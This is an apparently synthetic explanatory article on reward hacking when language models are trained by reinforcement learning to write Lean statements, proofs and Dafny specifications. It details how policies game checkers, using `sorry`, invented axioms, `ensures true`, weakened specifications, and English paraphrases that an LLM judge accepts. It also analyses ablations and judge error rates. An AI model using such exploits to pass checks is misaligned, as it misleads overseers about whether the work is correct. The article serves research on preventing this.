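# Reward signals that prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning for formal code and proof generation

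## The tasks, the checkers and the ways a reward can be exploited

A formal language is precise enough for a computer to check text written in it. Lean is a formal language for mathematics, and its checker decides whether a proof is complete. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that tries to prove that code satisfies its specification for every possible input. Language models now write both, and developers use reinforcement learning to make them better at it. The model produces several outputs for a task, a program scores each one, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the score the reward. They call the model being trained the policy, which means a rule that turns prompts into outputs.

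Ordinary training on code rewards a model for passing unit tests, but a program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs they leave out. A verifier covers all inputs, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train against one in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. But every checker checks only one narrow property, and worthless output can often pass. For example, a Lean statement can compile but be unrelated to the problem it should express, and a Dafny specification can verify but require nothing of the program. Earning a high reward with such output is usually called reward hacking. To prevent it, researchers combine several checks so that worthless output that passes one fails another.

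### Lean: compiling and proving

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement after the colon, and a proof after the sign `:=`.

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

Here `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value. Lean first works out what the statement means, which requires every symbol to exist and all the types to fit together. Then its kernel, a small core program, checks the finished proof.

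Authors often want the statement checked before they have a proof, and for this Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal. The manual of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, describes it as a temporary stand-in that keeps an unfinished proof syntactically correct. A beginner's introduction, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, replaces the proof that 2 = 2 with `sorry` and shows the goal vanish from the editor. Lean accepts this line just as readily:

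```
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

The file compiles, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. A training system that looks for errors and ignores warnings will pass it.

When Lean code compiles, Lean has found no errors, but a proof may still be incomplete. A theorem is proved only when the kernel has accepted a proof with nothing missing. The command `#print axioms` can confirm this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. Lean implements the placeholder `sorry` through an axiom named `sorryAx`, and the manual chapter *Axioms* warns that this axiom can prove anything. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the theorem's own proof or something it relies on is unfinished. The command is needed because a theorem with a complete proof of its own can still rely on a lemma that ends in `sorry`. In that case, the editor shows the usual check marks beside the theorem, according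 to the guide to validating proofs in Lean's language reference.

According to the same guide, Lean can verify that a statement has a proof but cannot determine whether the statement is the intended one.

### Dafny: verifying

A Dafny method carries its specification in its header. A `requires` clause is a precondition, which the caller must meet. An `ensures` clause is a postcondition, which the method must deliver. The beginner's guide to Dafny uses the absolute value, condensed here:

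```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  y := if x < 0 then -x else x;
}
```

Dafny verifies this method, which means it has proved that the returned `y` is at least zero for every integer `x`, that the code terminates, and that it causes no run-time errors such as division by zero. The verifier turns the code and specification into logical claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the code may be wrong or the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists.

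Now replace the whole body with `y := 0;`. The method still verifies, because zero is at least zero. The guide makes this substitution itself, to show that a postcondition admits every method that satisfies it, and that only a stronger one singles out the absolute value:

```
  ensures y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
```

Dafny also has placeholders. The statement `assume P` makes the verifier take `P` as true without proof, and a lemma without a body counts as an axiom. According to the Dafny reference manual, both are intended for work in progress, and `assume` triggers a warning that the `{:axiom}` attribute turns off.

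### Four tasks

Autoformalization is the translation of a mathematical statement from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. One problem in *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks for a proof that a holomorphic function with constant imaginary part is constant. The policy has to state the theorem in Lean without proving it, so a correct answer ends in `sorry`. The compiler can check the syntax, but it never receives the English text, so it cannot check whether the two statements match. That requires a consistency check, usually by a second language model acting as judge.

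When the task is to prove a given statement, the theorem is fixed and the policy writes the proof. A proof that contains `sorry` fails, although `sorry` is harmless in a translation. The checker also has to confirm that the theorem has not changed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a proof-writing model from the company Meituan, describes scoring complete proofs with both Lean's check and a comparison of the final theorem with the original, to stop the model from changing what it has to prove.

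Writing a specification reverses the roles. The program is fixed, and the policy writes the preconditions and postconditions, along with whatever hints the verifier needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, state exactly what verification leaves open. A specification admits an input $x$ with an output $y$ when

$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x,y)$$

is true. Write $P$ for the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and $S$ for the set that the specification admits. Dafny proves $P \subseteq S$: everything the program does is allowed. It does not prove $S \subseteq P$, that nothing else is. With the postcondition `ensures true`, or the precondition `requires false`, the set $S$ contains every pair there is, and verification succeeds for any program.

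Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In an example from the *SpecRL* paper, a method returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A specification requires the array to be non-empty and the result to be no smaller than any element. The method verifies against this specification, which would also allow the answer 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. This matters because Dafny checks code that calls a method using only the method's specification, so it could not prove that the result is in the array.

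Ma and colleagues study the remaining task, writing code with its proof for a given specification. The policy writes the implementation and the annotations that help prove it correct, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true at every pass through a loop), but must leave the specification unchanged. In their small example, the method `Find` searches an array `a` for a value `x` and returns an index `i`. It has three postconditions: `i` lies between zero and the length of the array; if `i` is below the length, the element at `i` equals `x`; and no earlier element equals `x`. Together they force `i` to be the first position of `x`, or the length of the array if `x` is absent. Without the last postcondition, the one-line body `i := a.Length;` verifies, even though it reports every element as missing. It verifies because the index is in the permitted range and the second postcondition applies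 only to smaller indices.

| Task | What the checker tests | What it leaves untested | Cheapest worthless output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a statement (Lean compiler) | The statement is well-formed | Whether it means the same as the source text | `theorem t : False := sorry` |
| Proving a given statement (Lean) | The proof establishes the theorem now in the file | Whether that is the theorem originally set | `sorry`, if warnings do not count; otherwise a false axiom, or a theorem rewritten as `True` |
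| Writing a specification (Dafny verifier) | The program satisfies the specification | Whether the specification rules anything out | `ensures true` |
| Writing code and proof for a given specification (Dafny verifier) | The code satisfies the specification now in the file | Whether anyone altered the specification, and whether it captured the purpose to begin with | `assume false`, or a postcondition weakened to `true` |

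### How training amplifies a lucky exploit

The *FormaRL* and *SpecRL* systems and that of Ma and colleagues all train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts every reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

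When the reward is given for the whole output, every token in that output gets the same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

If one output in a group of four passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The population standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by 4, is √3/4, or about 0.433. The passing output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 3, giving 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

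Suppose the only passing output in a group is an exploit, a statement that compiles but means nothing. The update makes that output more likely, so later groups contain more copies of it. The population formula gives the following sequence.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
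| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A passing output gets a larger advantage when fewer outputs in its group pass. A lone pass among $G$ outputs has an advantage of √(G−1), which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in the groups of 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias: when nearly all outputs to a question score alike, the standard deviation is low and the advantages are large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, qualify this by proving that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update for the whole prompt is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average passing and the average failing direction. For comparable directions, the total update is therefore largest when half the outputs pass. In a group of four, the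 standard deviation is 0.5 with two passes and 0.433 with one. But the two passes share the positive part of the update, while a lone exploit receives all of it.

In the last row, every output is an exploit and every reward is 1, so all advantages are zero and the reward doesn't move the policy away from the exploit. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages are also zero when all four outputs fail, as is normal on hard problems. If each output passes independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ outputs will all pass or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44 percent for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

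Hard prompts are therefore the most exposed to exploits. When no honest attempt in a group succeeds, only an exploit can have a positive advantage. Even a rare exploit can be reinforced, since one that appears in 1% of samples will appear in about 8% of groups of eight. When a group contains both an honest success and an exploit, both have reward 1 and the update favors them equally.

The original algorithm penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Both *FormaRL* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* omit this penalty, citing training stability or bias in how it is computed. That may be sound engineering, but it means that preventing reward hacking depends more on the reward.

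### Reward hacking and its four routes

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which training optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. No useful combination of checks will satisfy it, so the practical question is which exploits a policy can reach in training.

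*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead sets a threshold, and counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy. This definition fits formal code poorly, because a starting model that never produces a correct translation has a true reward of zero, and no later policy can fall below that, however much empty output it learns to produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of solving the intended task, which suits these experiments better. The loopholes in Lean and Dafny fall into four groups.

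Trivial output, such as `ensures true` or a theorem that states `False` and ends in `sorry`, is well-formed but has no useful content. It scores well whenever the reward depends only on form. Sometimes the task itself causes the problem, because a specification as weak as `y >= 0` allows a constant answer.

The opposite exploit is to produce output in the wrong language. If the reward doesn't include a compiler, the policy can return the original English sentence instead of Lean, and a judge that compares meanings may approve it because the two sentences are identical. Huang and colleagues saw *FormaRL* policies collapse into one or the other of these two exploits, depending on which of its two checks they removed.

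A policy can exploit the reward by changing the task to an easier one. It can weaken a postcondition, narrow a precondition to exclude the difficult inputs, or edit the theorem. It can also change the theorem's meaning without editing its statement, by redefining a symbol or a piece of notation. To guard against this, Lean's guide recommends the tool `comparator`, which checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on exactly match a trusted original. The guide recommends the same level of checking for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for malicious ones.

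An assumed or unfinished proof keeps the task intact and skips the work. Forbidding `sorry` is not enough, because a policy can declare a falsehood as an axiom, and from a false axiom, as Lean's chapter on the subject shows, anything follows. The crudest version declares the very thing it has to prove:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 = 5
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

The proof contains no placeholder and the kernel accepts it, but `#print axioms` would list the invented axiom. In Dafny, `assume` and lemmas without bodies also introduce claims without proof. Ma and colleagues use an integrity audit to check for both changed tasks and assumed proofs, and its verdict overrides the verifier's.

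### What different kinds of evidence can show

Ablations, which remove one component of the reward and repeat the training, give the most direct evidence that a check is needed. If the policy then starts producing junk, the component was blocking an exploit that this model could find on this data. An ablation that changes nothing is less conclusive, because a longer run or a stronger model might still have found the exploit.

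Researchers test judges on formal statements already known to be correct or wrong, measuring recall, the share of correct statements that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The wrong statements in these tests are mostly ordinary mistakes, but training favors whatever errors the judge misses, so specificity may well be lower during training. Theoretical analysis can derive how a given error rate affects the policy, as far as its assumptions about the errors hold.

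Controlled comparisons train the same model on the same data under different rewards. Ma and colleagues compare partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward this way. A better final model is evidence for its reward, but the gain may have little to do with exploits. It may come from having fewer groups of attempts that all get the same reward and so give no training signal.

Training logs can show that an exploit occurred, but not how often it occurs. In one logged Dafny task from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the postcondition required only a nonnegative number, so returning a constant could earn the verifier's reward. Measuring frequency requires audits, in which people or stricter tools recheck output that the checker accepted and count how much of it is worthless. An audit's reliability depends on the auditor, and if the auditor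 is another language model, it may miss the same errors as the judge.

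## Removing one check at a time in statement translation

In *FormaRL*, Huang and colleagues trained a policy to translate mathematics into Lean, using a reward that included a syntax check and a consistency check, then retrained with each check removed in turn. Removing either check produced a policy that translated nothing. They also argue that using both checks left no reward hacking, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

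### From data filter to reward

The two checks were first used to filter a dataset. Ying, Wu and colleagues built *Lean Workbook* (2024) by having a language model translate 327,870 problems from a mathematics contest forum into Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof. Of these translations, 205,079 compiled, but many did not match the original problem. So the model also translated each compiling statement back into English, and a second model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, judged whether the result was the "same" as the original or "different". This step rejected 72% of the compiling statements, leaving 57,231.

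To estimate how many of those were right, the team checked 95 by hand, five or ten from each common topic, and found 85 correct. Weighting the topics by size gives the paper's reported accuracy of 93.5%.

A model is less likely to learn to exploit a check that only filters its outputs, because it is not trained on the verdicts. Ying and colleagues moved a step closer to such training when they fine-tuned their translation model on the accepted statements and ran it again. The number of statements passing both checks rose to 82,893, but human reviewers found more mistakes in the new set's number theory problems, especially those about primes and about largest or smallest values. Some of the added problems may have been harder, but one would also expect this pattern if the model had learned errors that the filter lets through.

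### The reward and the training run

Huang and colleagues kept the compile test but shortened the second step by having the judge compare the Lean statement directly with the English problem, without first translating it back into English. A program extracts the Lean code from the policy's response, adds a fixed header that imports Mathlib, and compiles it. The program then strips comments and passes the statement to the judge. Without this step, a policy could paste the English problem into a comment, which Lean would ignore but the judge would read.

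The judge's short instructions are to decide whether the two versions are equivalent, meaning that they have exactly the same conditions and conclusions, and to answer "false" if the formal statement is empty or oddly formatted. If the program cannot find a verdict in the judge's answer, it counts the answer as "false". The judge samples its answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so the same statement can pass one time and fail another.

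The reward is 1 if the statement passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The team used DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, as the judge during training and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for most of the evaluation.

The training data consisted of 859 problems in English. Of these, 488 came from miniF2F, a benchmark of school and contest mathematics, and 371 from ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Both benchmarks include correct Lean translations, but the training did not use them. The GRPO algorithm went through the data three times and sampled four translations per problem each time, for a total of about 10,300, which is a short run for reinforcement learning.

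### Two collapses

The ablation compares three rewards on the ProofNet problems. Each middle column counts every output that passes its check, whether or not the output passes the other check.

| Reward used in training | Compiles | Judge finds it consistent | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |
| Syntax check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency check only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

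Huang and colleagues illustrate each row with an output for the exercise on holomorphic functions with constant imaginary part. With only the syntax check, the policy wrote this:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The theorem's name roughly fits the exercise, but a name doesn't affect what a theorem states. The statement here is `False`, and the policy gave similarly irrelevant statements for every problem.

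With only the consistency check, it wrote this:

```
holomorphic_open_omega f Ω → Re_constant f → Constant f := sorry
```

The team describes this policy as copying natural language from the problem into its answer. The example is a slightly more cunning version of that: English phrases, run together into names that look like Lean predicates but that nobody has defined. A human reader can guess the meaning, and apparently so can a judge. It accepted 277 of the 371 outputs, of which exactly one compiled. (Both examples refer to the real part of the function and the exercise to the imaginary part. ProofNet has an exercise on each, and the table may have mixed them up.)

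These 371 problems were also in the training set. That would matter for a claim about generalization, but this comparison is about the behavior each reward encourages, and the training problems are suitable for studying that.

The table's caption names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, but the figures in the top row are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Either the caption is wrong, or the comparison changed the model along with the reward. The main finding holds in both cases, because the runs with one check ended with less of ProofNet passing both checks than either model achieved before training (1.62% and 4.04%).

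Each row appears to be a single run of a small model, with 7 billion parameters. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (2025), which also trains a policy to write Lean statements, partly corroborates the first collapse. It reports that rewarding compilation alone yields well-formed but vacuous output.

### Why neither policy recovers

The paper has no training logs, so the mechanism has to come from the algorithm and the published rates.

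If the syntax check is the only check, most groups of outputs produce no update at first. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes a compiling statement for 2.43% of ProofNet problems, so about 91% of groups of four contain no passing output. The check also favors statements that need few library names, so the outputs that pass in the remaining 9% are not a fair sample of honest attempts. An honest statement about holomorphic functions needs the right library names for "open set", "differentiable" and other terms, and could fail on any of them, while `False` needs no library names. In the paper's example, GPT-4o captured the meaning of an exercise but still failed because it got Mathlib's names wrong.

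Once sampled, a trivial statement almost always passes, and as the only pass in its group it gets the largest possible advantage, 1.73. `False` earns the reward on all 859 problems, so every update reinforces the same output, whereas a correct statement about holomorphic functions mostly reinforces tokens that suit that exercise.

Once the policy writes `False` every time, all rewards are 1 and all advantages are zero. If it still samples an occasional honest attempt, that attempt earns 1 when it compiles, the same as `False`. When it fails to compile, it is the only failure in its group and gets an advantage of −1.73. The few remaining updates therefore push the policy further away from honest attempts, and no drift penalty pulls it back toward the starting model.

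The judge-only collapse has a different cause. A real formalization must specify details such as the domain of the function, the order of the quantifiers and the type of each variable, and a judge looking for "exactly the same conditions" can object to any of them. A paraphrase in invented names adds no details that the source doesn't contain, so the judge has less to object to. The judge's acceptance rates fit this explanation, at 74.66% for the paraphrases and 57.14% for the outputs from the policy trained with both checks.

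The instruction to reject odd formats should have prevented this but didn't. One likely reason is that the training judge, DeepSeek-V3, is unreliable about what Lean's library contains. When the team used it to translate ProofNet statements, only 2.70% of them compiled. A model that so often gets the names wrong is unlikely to detect that `Re_constant` doesn't exist.

A quarter of this policy's outputs still fail, so roughly two thirds of its groups should contain both passes and failures, and the policy should still receive updates. But those updates favor wordings that the judge accepts, and compiling earns no extra reward. To return to writing Lean, the policy would have to find real formalizations that the judge accepts more often than paraphrases, and the published rates suggest that the judge accepts them less often.

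### What an average of the two checks would pay

A designer who accepts that both checks are necessary might still average them, so that a statement passing one check earns half the reward. Partial credit is attractive when few statements pass both. Huang and colleagues did not train with an average, but the published rates are enough to calculate what each of the three finished policies would earn under that reward.

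| Policy | Conjunctive reward | Average of the two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with both checks | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Writes `False` | 0 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases in invented names | 0 | 0.37 |

Under the averaged reward, the policy that writes `False` earns more than the one that translates a quarter of the problems. A perfect translator would still earn 1, but writing `False` earns more than any policy the training reached. It also earns far more than the untrained model, which compiles 2.43% of the time and would need the judge to accept more than 97.5% of its outputs to average more than 0.50.

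The algorithm makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which discards the scale of the reward. If `False` receives 0.5 in a group where the other three outputs receive 0, its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had received 1. If the group instead contains `False`, one fully correct translation and two failures, the rewards under the average are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.30, 1.51, −0.90 and −0.90. The update still makes `False` more likely. Under the conjunctive reward, `False` receives 0 and its advantage is −0.58.

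Unequal weights could help in principle. Let $w$ be the weight on the syntax check and $1-w$ the weight on the consistency check. At the published rates, `False` gets more reward than the properly trained policy when $w$ is above 0.47, and the paraphrases get more when $w$ is below 0.33. Between those values the properly trained policy gets the most reward, though never by much. But a designer would have to know the rates before training to pick such a weight, and this range applies to finished policies. Early in training, when almost no faithful translations compile, the exploits do better relative to the policy being trained than they do in this comparison.

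The same problem appears in other work. *SpecRL*, a study of Dafny specifications, sets the reward for vacuous specifications to zero, because one that verifies can otherwise outscore a meaningful one that fails. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a policy doing office work could write plain text into a file with a Word extension and still collect partial credit for the content. Multiplying the content score by a file-validity test stopped this, and without the test, training reward collapsed after step 40. *ReForm* (2025), which like *FormaRL* translates mathematical statements into Lean, keeps the conjunction for the finished statement and adds a separate reward for the model's critiques of its own drafts.

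When a translation must pass every check to earn a reward, a weak model almost never earns one. At the starting rate of 1.62% on ProofNet, only about 6% of groups would contain a success. Learning probably began with the miniF2F problems, where the same model starts at 10.66% and about 36% of groups would contain a success. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct was too weak to learn even from those, so the team first had to fine-tune it on 1,000 translation pairs from *Lean Workbook*.

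### Results with both checks

Training with the full reward raised the share of problems for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed both checks at the first attempt from 22.54% to 57.58% on miniF2F and from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet. To test on problems outside the training set, Huang and colleagues compiled uproof, which contains 5,273 proof problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks. On a random 1,000 of these, the rate rose from 2.4% to 9.6%.

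For comparison, the same base model was fine-tuned to imitate existing translations, using 25,200 pairs from *Lean Workbook*. It reached 7.5% on uproof on the first attempt. The gap was wider with sixteen attempts per problem, where the model trained with the reward reached 33.6% and the fine-tuned model 21.2%. On miniF2F the two methods were nearly level (57.58% and 56.35%). The team also applied its reward to RAutoformalizer, an existing translator trained on 243,000 pairs. Its first-attempt rate on uproof rose from 6.2% to 11.9%, but its rate over sixteen attempts rose only from 24.4% to 25.7%.

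The *FormaRL* model's whole advantage over the fine-tuned model depends on the judge's verdicts, and the judge, unlike the compiler, makes mistakes. On ProofNet, statements from the fine-tuned model and the *FormaRL* model compile at nearly the same rate, 35.85% and 35.58%. Of the statements that compile, the judge accepts 53% from the fine-tuned model and 73% from the *FormaRL* model. On uproof, it accepts 37% and 52%, respectively.

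### How often the judge is wrong

Huang and colleagues measured each judge's recall on the correct translations that come with the two benchmarks. They measured specificity on incorrect statements, which a language model made from correct ones by adding, removing or changing a condition or a conclusion.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on miniF2F | 88.52% | 84.22% | 87.29% |
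| Recall on ProofNet | 76.82% | 72.51% | 78.59% |
| Specificity on miniF2F | 98.57% | 97.95% | 92.22% |
| Specificity on ProofNet | 93.53% | 90.84% | 79.68% |

All three judges do worse on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, the training judge, withholds the reward from almost a quarter of correct translations and gives it to about one in fifteen spoiled ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced most of the published scores, accepts one in five spoiled translations.

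These rates are for ordinary mistakes, and the ablation shows that they predict little about output that has adapted to a judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected about 80% of the spoiled ProofNet statements but only about 25% of the paraphrases from the judge-only run. The paraphrases do preserve the meaning, and their flaw is that they aren't Lean. But the policy that produced them had trained against DeepSeek-V3, so what it learned about getting output accepted by one judge carried over to another.

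Errors also accumulate when a judge picks the best of many attempts. The paper reports specificity over eight attempts as 52.31% on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet. These figures are exactly the eighth powers of the Qwen judge's rates, so the calculation assumes that all eight statements are wrong and that the judge's errors are independent. The team therefore lets the compiler choose, and sends only the first compiling attempt to the judge. By contrast, *Herald* (2024), a dataset of Lean statements with English annotations, uses the *Lean Workbook* filter to score translation models and counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts passes. On the same assumptions, even a judge with a specificity of 98.57% would reject all 128 wrong attempts only 16% of the time.

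The team also repeated the training with the weaker Qwen model as the judge. On uproof, the resulting policy compiled more often at the first attempt than the one trained with DeepSeek-V3 (28.5% against 18.6%), but the scoring judge accepted a smaller share of what compiled (41% against 52%). In the final score, the weaker judge's policy led at one attempt (11.7% to 9.6%) and trailed at sixteen (31.3% to 33.6%), so the paper's claim that the stronger judge is consistently better holds only for multiple attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also did the scoring, so the policy trained with it was scored by its own training judge. The shift toward statements that compile but match less well looks like a mild form of the first collapse, because compiling alone decides more of the reward when the judge rejects less. The weaker judge was still good enough to prevent a full collapse.

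### Whether any reward hacking remained

Huang and colleagues report no evidence of reward hacking in the policy trained with both checks. Their main support is a manual review of 100 samples from each of two translators, which measured how many compiling statements match their source.

| Translator | Correct by manual review | Accepted by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% |
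| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct after *FormaRL* | 38.8% | 50.4% |

The judge scores both too high, by 12.4 and 11.6 points. The argument is that if reinforcement learning had taught the policy to fool the judge, the second gap should be larger than the first, but it is slightly smaller.

The review shows that human readers also prefer the *FormaRL* output. This matters because it is the only result in the paper that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. With 100 samples each, the 13.8-point improvement has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

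The comparison is much less informative as a test for hacking. The judge's percentages equal ratios from the main results on uproof (24.4/65.2 and 33.6/66.7, the final scores with sixteen attempts divided by the compile rates), so they seem to describe all 1,000 problems rather than the statements that people reviewed. If so, nobody has compared the two verdicts statement by statement. The change in the gap would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the judge's leniency could have doubled without this review detecting it.

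The steady gap is also weaker evidence against hacking than the paper suggests, because after *FormaRL* there are fewer wrong statements for the judge to accept by mistake (61% of the total instead of 75%). If the judge accepted wrong statements at the same rate as before, the gap should have shrunk more than it did. Assuming the judge recognizes correct statements equally well in both sets, the share of wrong statements it accepts rose from 17% to 19% if its recall is perfect, or from 24% to 33% if its recall is the 78.59% measured on ProofNet. The sample is too small for this increase to prove hacking.

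The second piece of support is a rescoring by other judges. It compares RAutoformalizer with a different *FormaRL* policy, the one built on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Scoring judge | ProofNet, RAutoformalizer | ProofNet, *FormaRL* | uproof, RAutoformalizer | uproof, *FormaRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.68% | 31.81% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.98% | 27.49% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
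| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.52% | 26.68% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

*FormaRL* notes that its policy leads in every row. The policy gets its lowest scores from DeepSeek-V3, the judge it trained against. A policy that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's particular weaknesses should have scored highest with that judge, so this is evidence against that kind of hacking.

The *FormaRL* policy's lead over RAutoformalizer shrinks under the stricter judge. On ProofNet it falls from 12.1 points under the Qwen judge to 9.2 under DeepSeek-V3, which is still substantial. On uproof it falls from 2.4 points to 0.3, or three problems in a thousand. The stricter judge lowers RAutoformalizer's uproof score by 18% and the *FormaRL* policy's by 37%, so a larger share of the trained policy's score on these unfamiliar problems came from output that only the more lenient judge accepts. Reward hacking would shift the scores in this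 direction, though the shift need not mean that serious hacking occurred.

Even the run with both checks produced a flawed translation, as the paper's own example shows. The long theorem looks like a serious translation of the exercise on holomorphic functions, but its assumptions `h_f_holomorphic` and `h_im_constant` don't match their names. The first begins by requiring `IsOpen U ∧ …` of every set `U` of complex numbers, where `∧` means "and". The policy should have written "if `U` is open, then" instead of "`U` is open, and". Many sets, such as a single point, are not open, so no function can satisfy the assumption and the theorem holds vacuously. The second assumption requires only that when two values of the function are equal, their imaginary parts are equal too, which is true of every function.

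Huang and colleagues present this as a typical case and do not say whether the judge accepted it. It may well be an ordinary mistake by a small model. But stripping comments leaves the names of assumptions in place, and a judge that relies on those names will rate the translation as faithful, just as it did with `Re_constant f → Constant f`. This time most of the text is real Lean, and the syntax check does not reject impossible assumptions.

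## Other checks of meaning and how accurate they are

The *FormaRL* judge gave one yes-or-no verdict on a whole statement, and familiar-looking names could affect that verdict. Other researchers have tried stronger or more specialized judges, translated the Lean statement back into English to compare it with the source, or used Lean to prove the statement equivalent to a trusted one. Judges and back-translation don't need a trusted Lean version, but both pass many wrong statements. Equivalence proofs are stricter but require an existing correct Lean version.

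### Testing judges against experts

The largest of these tests comes from *ReForm*, the October 2025 paper on translating mathematics into Lean. Six doctoral students with Lean experience labeled 859 formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Two of them compared each statement with its English source, and a third settled the label. Six general models and one specialist model then judged the same statements. The specialist, CriticLean-14B, comes from *CriticLean* (2025), a project of ByteDance and Nanjing University.

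| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 96.9% | about 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 82.9% | about 83% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 87.3% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 77% |
| QwQ | 77.9% | 95.4% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 93.3% | 51% |

*ReForm* reports precision (the share of accepted statements that are correct) instead of specificity. The last column is based on the assumption that 534 of the 859 statements are correct. Accuracy calculated from that split matches the published figures almost exactly for five judges, and to within about a percentage point for GPT-5 and Gemini.

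A judge that accepted everything would be right 62% of the time, so accuracies near 80% are only about 18 points better. Two of the judges accept about half of the wrong statements. All seven models date from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

The annotators also found semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. One ProofNet entry changes a constant term of √11 to 11, and "degree at most 80" to "degree less than 80". The annotators also marked miniF2F entries wrong if they gave away the requested answer, which may be why the 859 contain more wrong statements than these two rates suggest. Huang and colleagues assumed the benchmark translations were correct when they measured their judges' recall, so some rejections they counted as mistakes were probably right.

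### A critic trained for the job

*CriticLean* trains its critic on 4,000 pairs of English and Lean statements, half of them correct, with feedback from human experts. The critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and its answer has the right format, and 0 otherwise. Since the labels are fixed in advance, the critic can't raise its reward by fooling another model. For supervised training, *CriticLean* also uses incorrect statements that Gemini 2.5 Pro made by choosing an error from an expert checklist and inserting it into a correct statement.

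The project's own benchmark has 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs. Fifty of the incorrect pairs don't compile, so a fifth of the errors can be caught without judging meaning. QwQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all score above 80 on this benchmark, but QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 score below 80% on the experts' test.

On that test, the specialist critic comes within four points of Qwen3-235B, a general model with about seventeen times as many parameters. The main benefit of specialization is therefore that the critic takes less compute to run. *ReForm* used the critic as its training judge for that reason, although the critic accepts about a third of wrong statements.

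### Scoring a statement part by part

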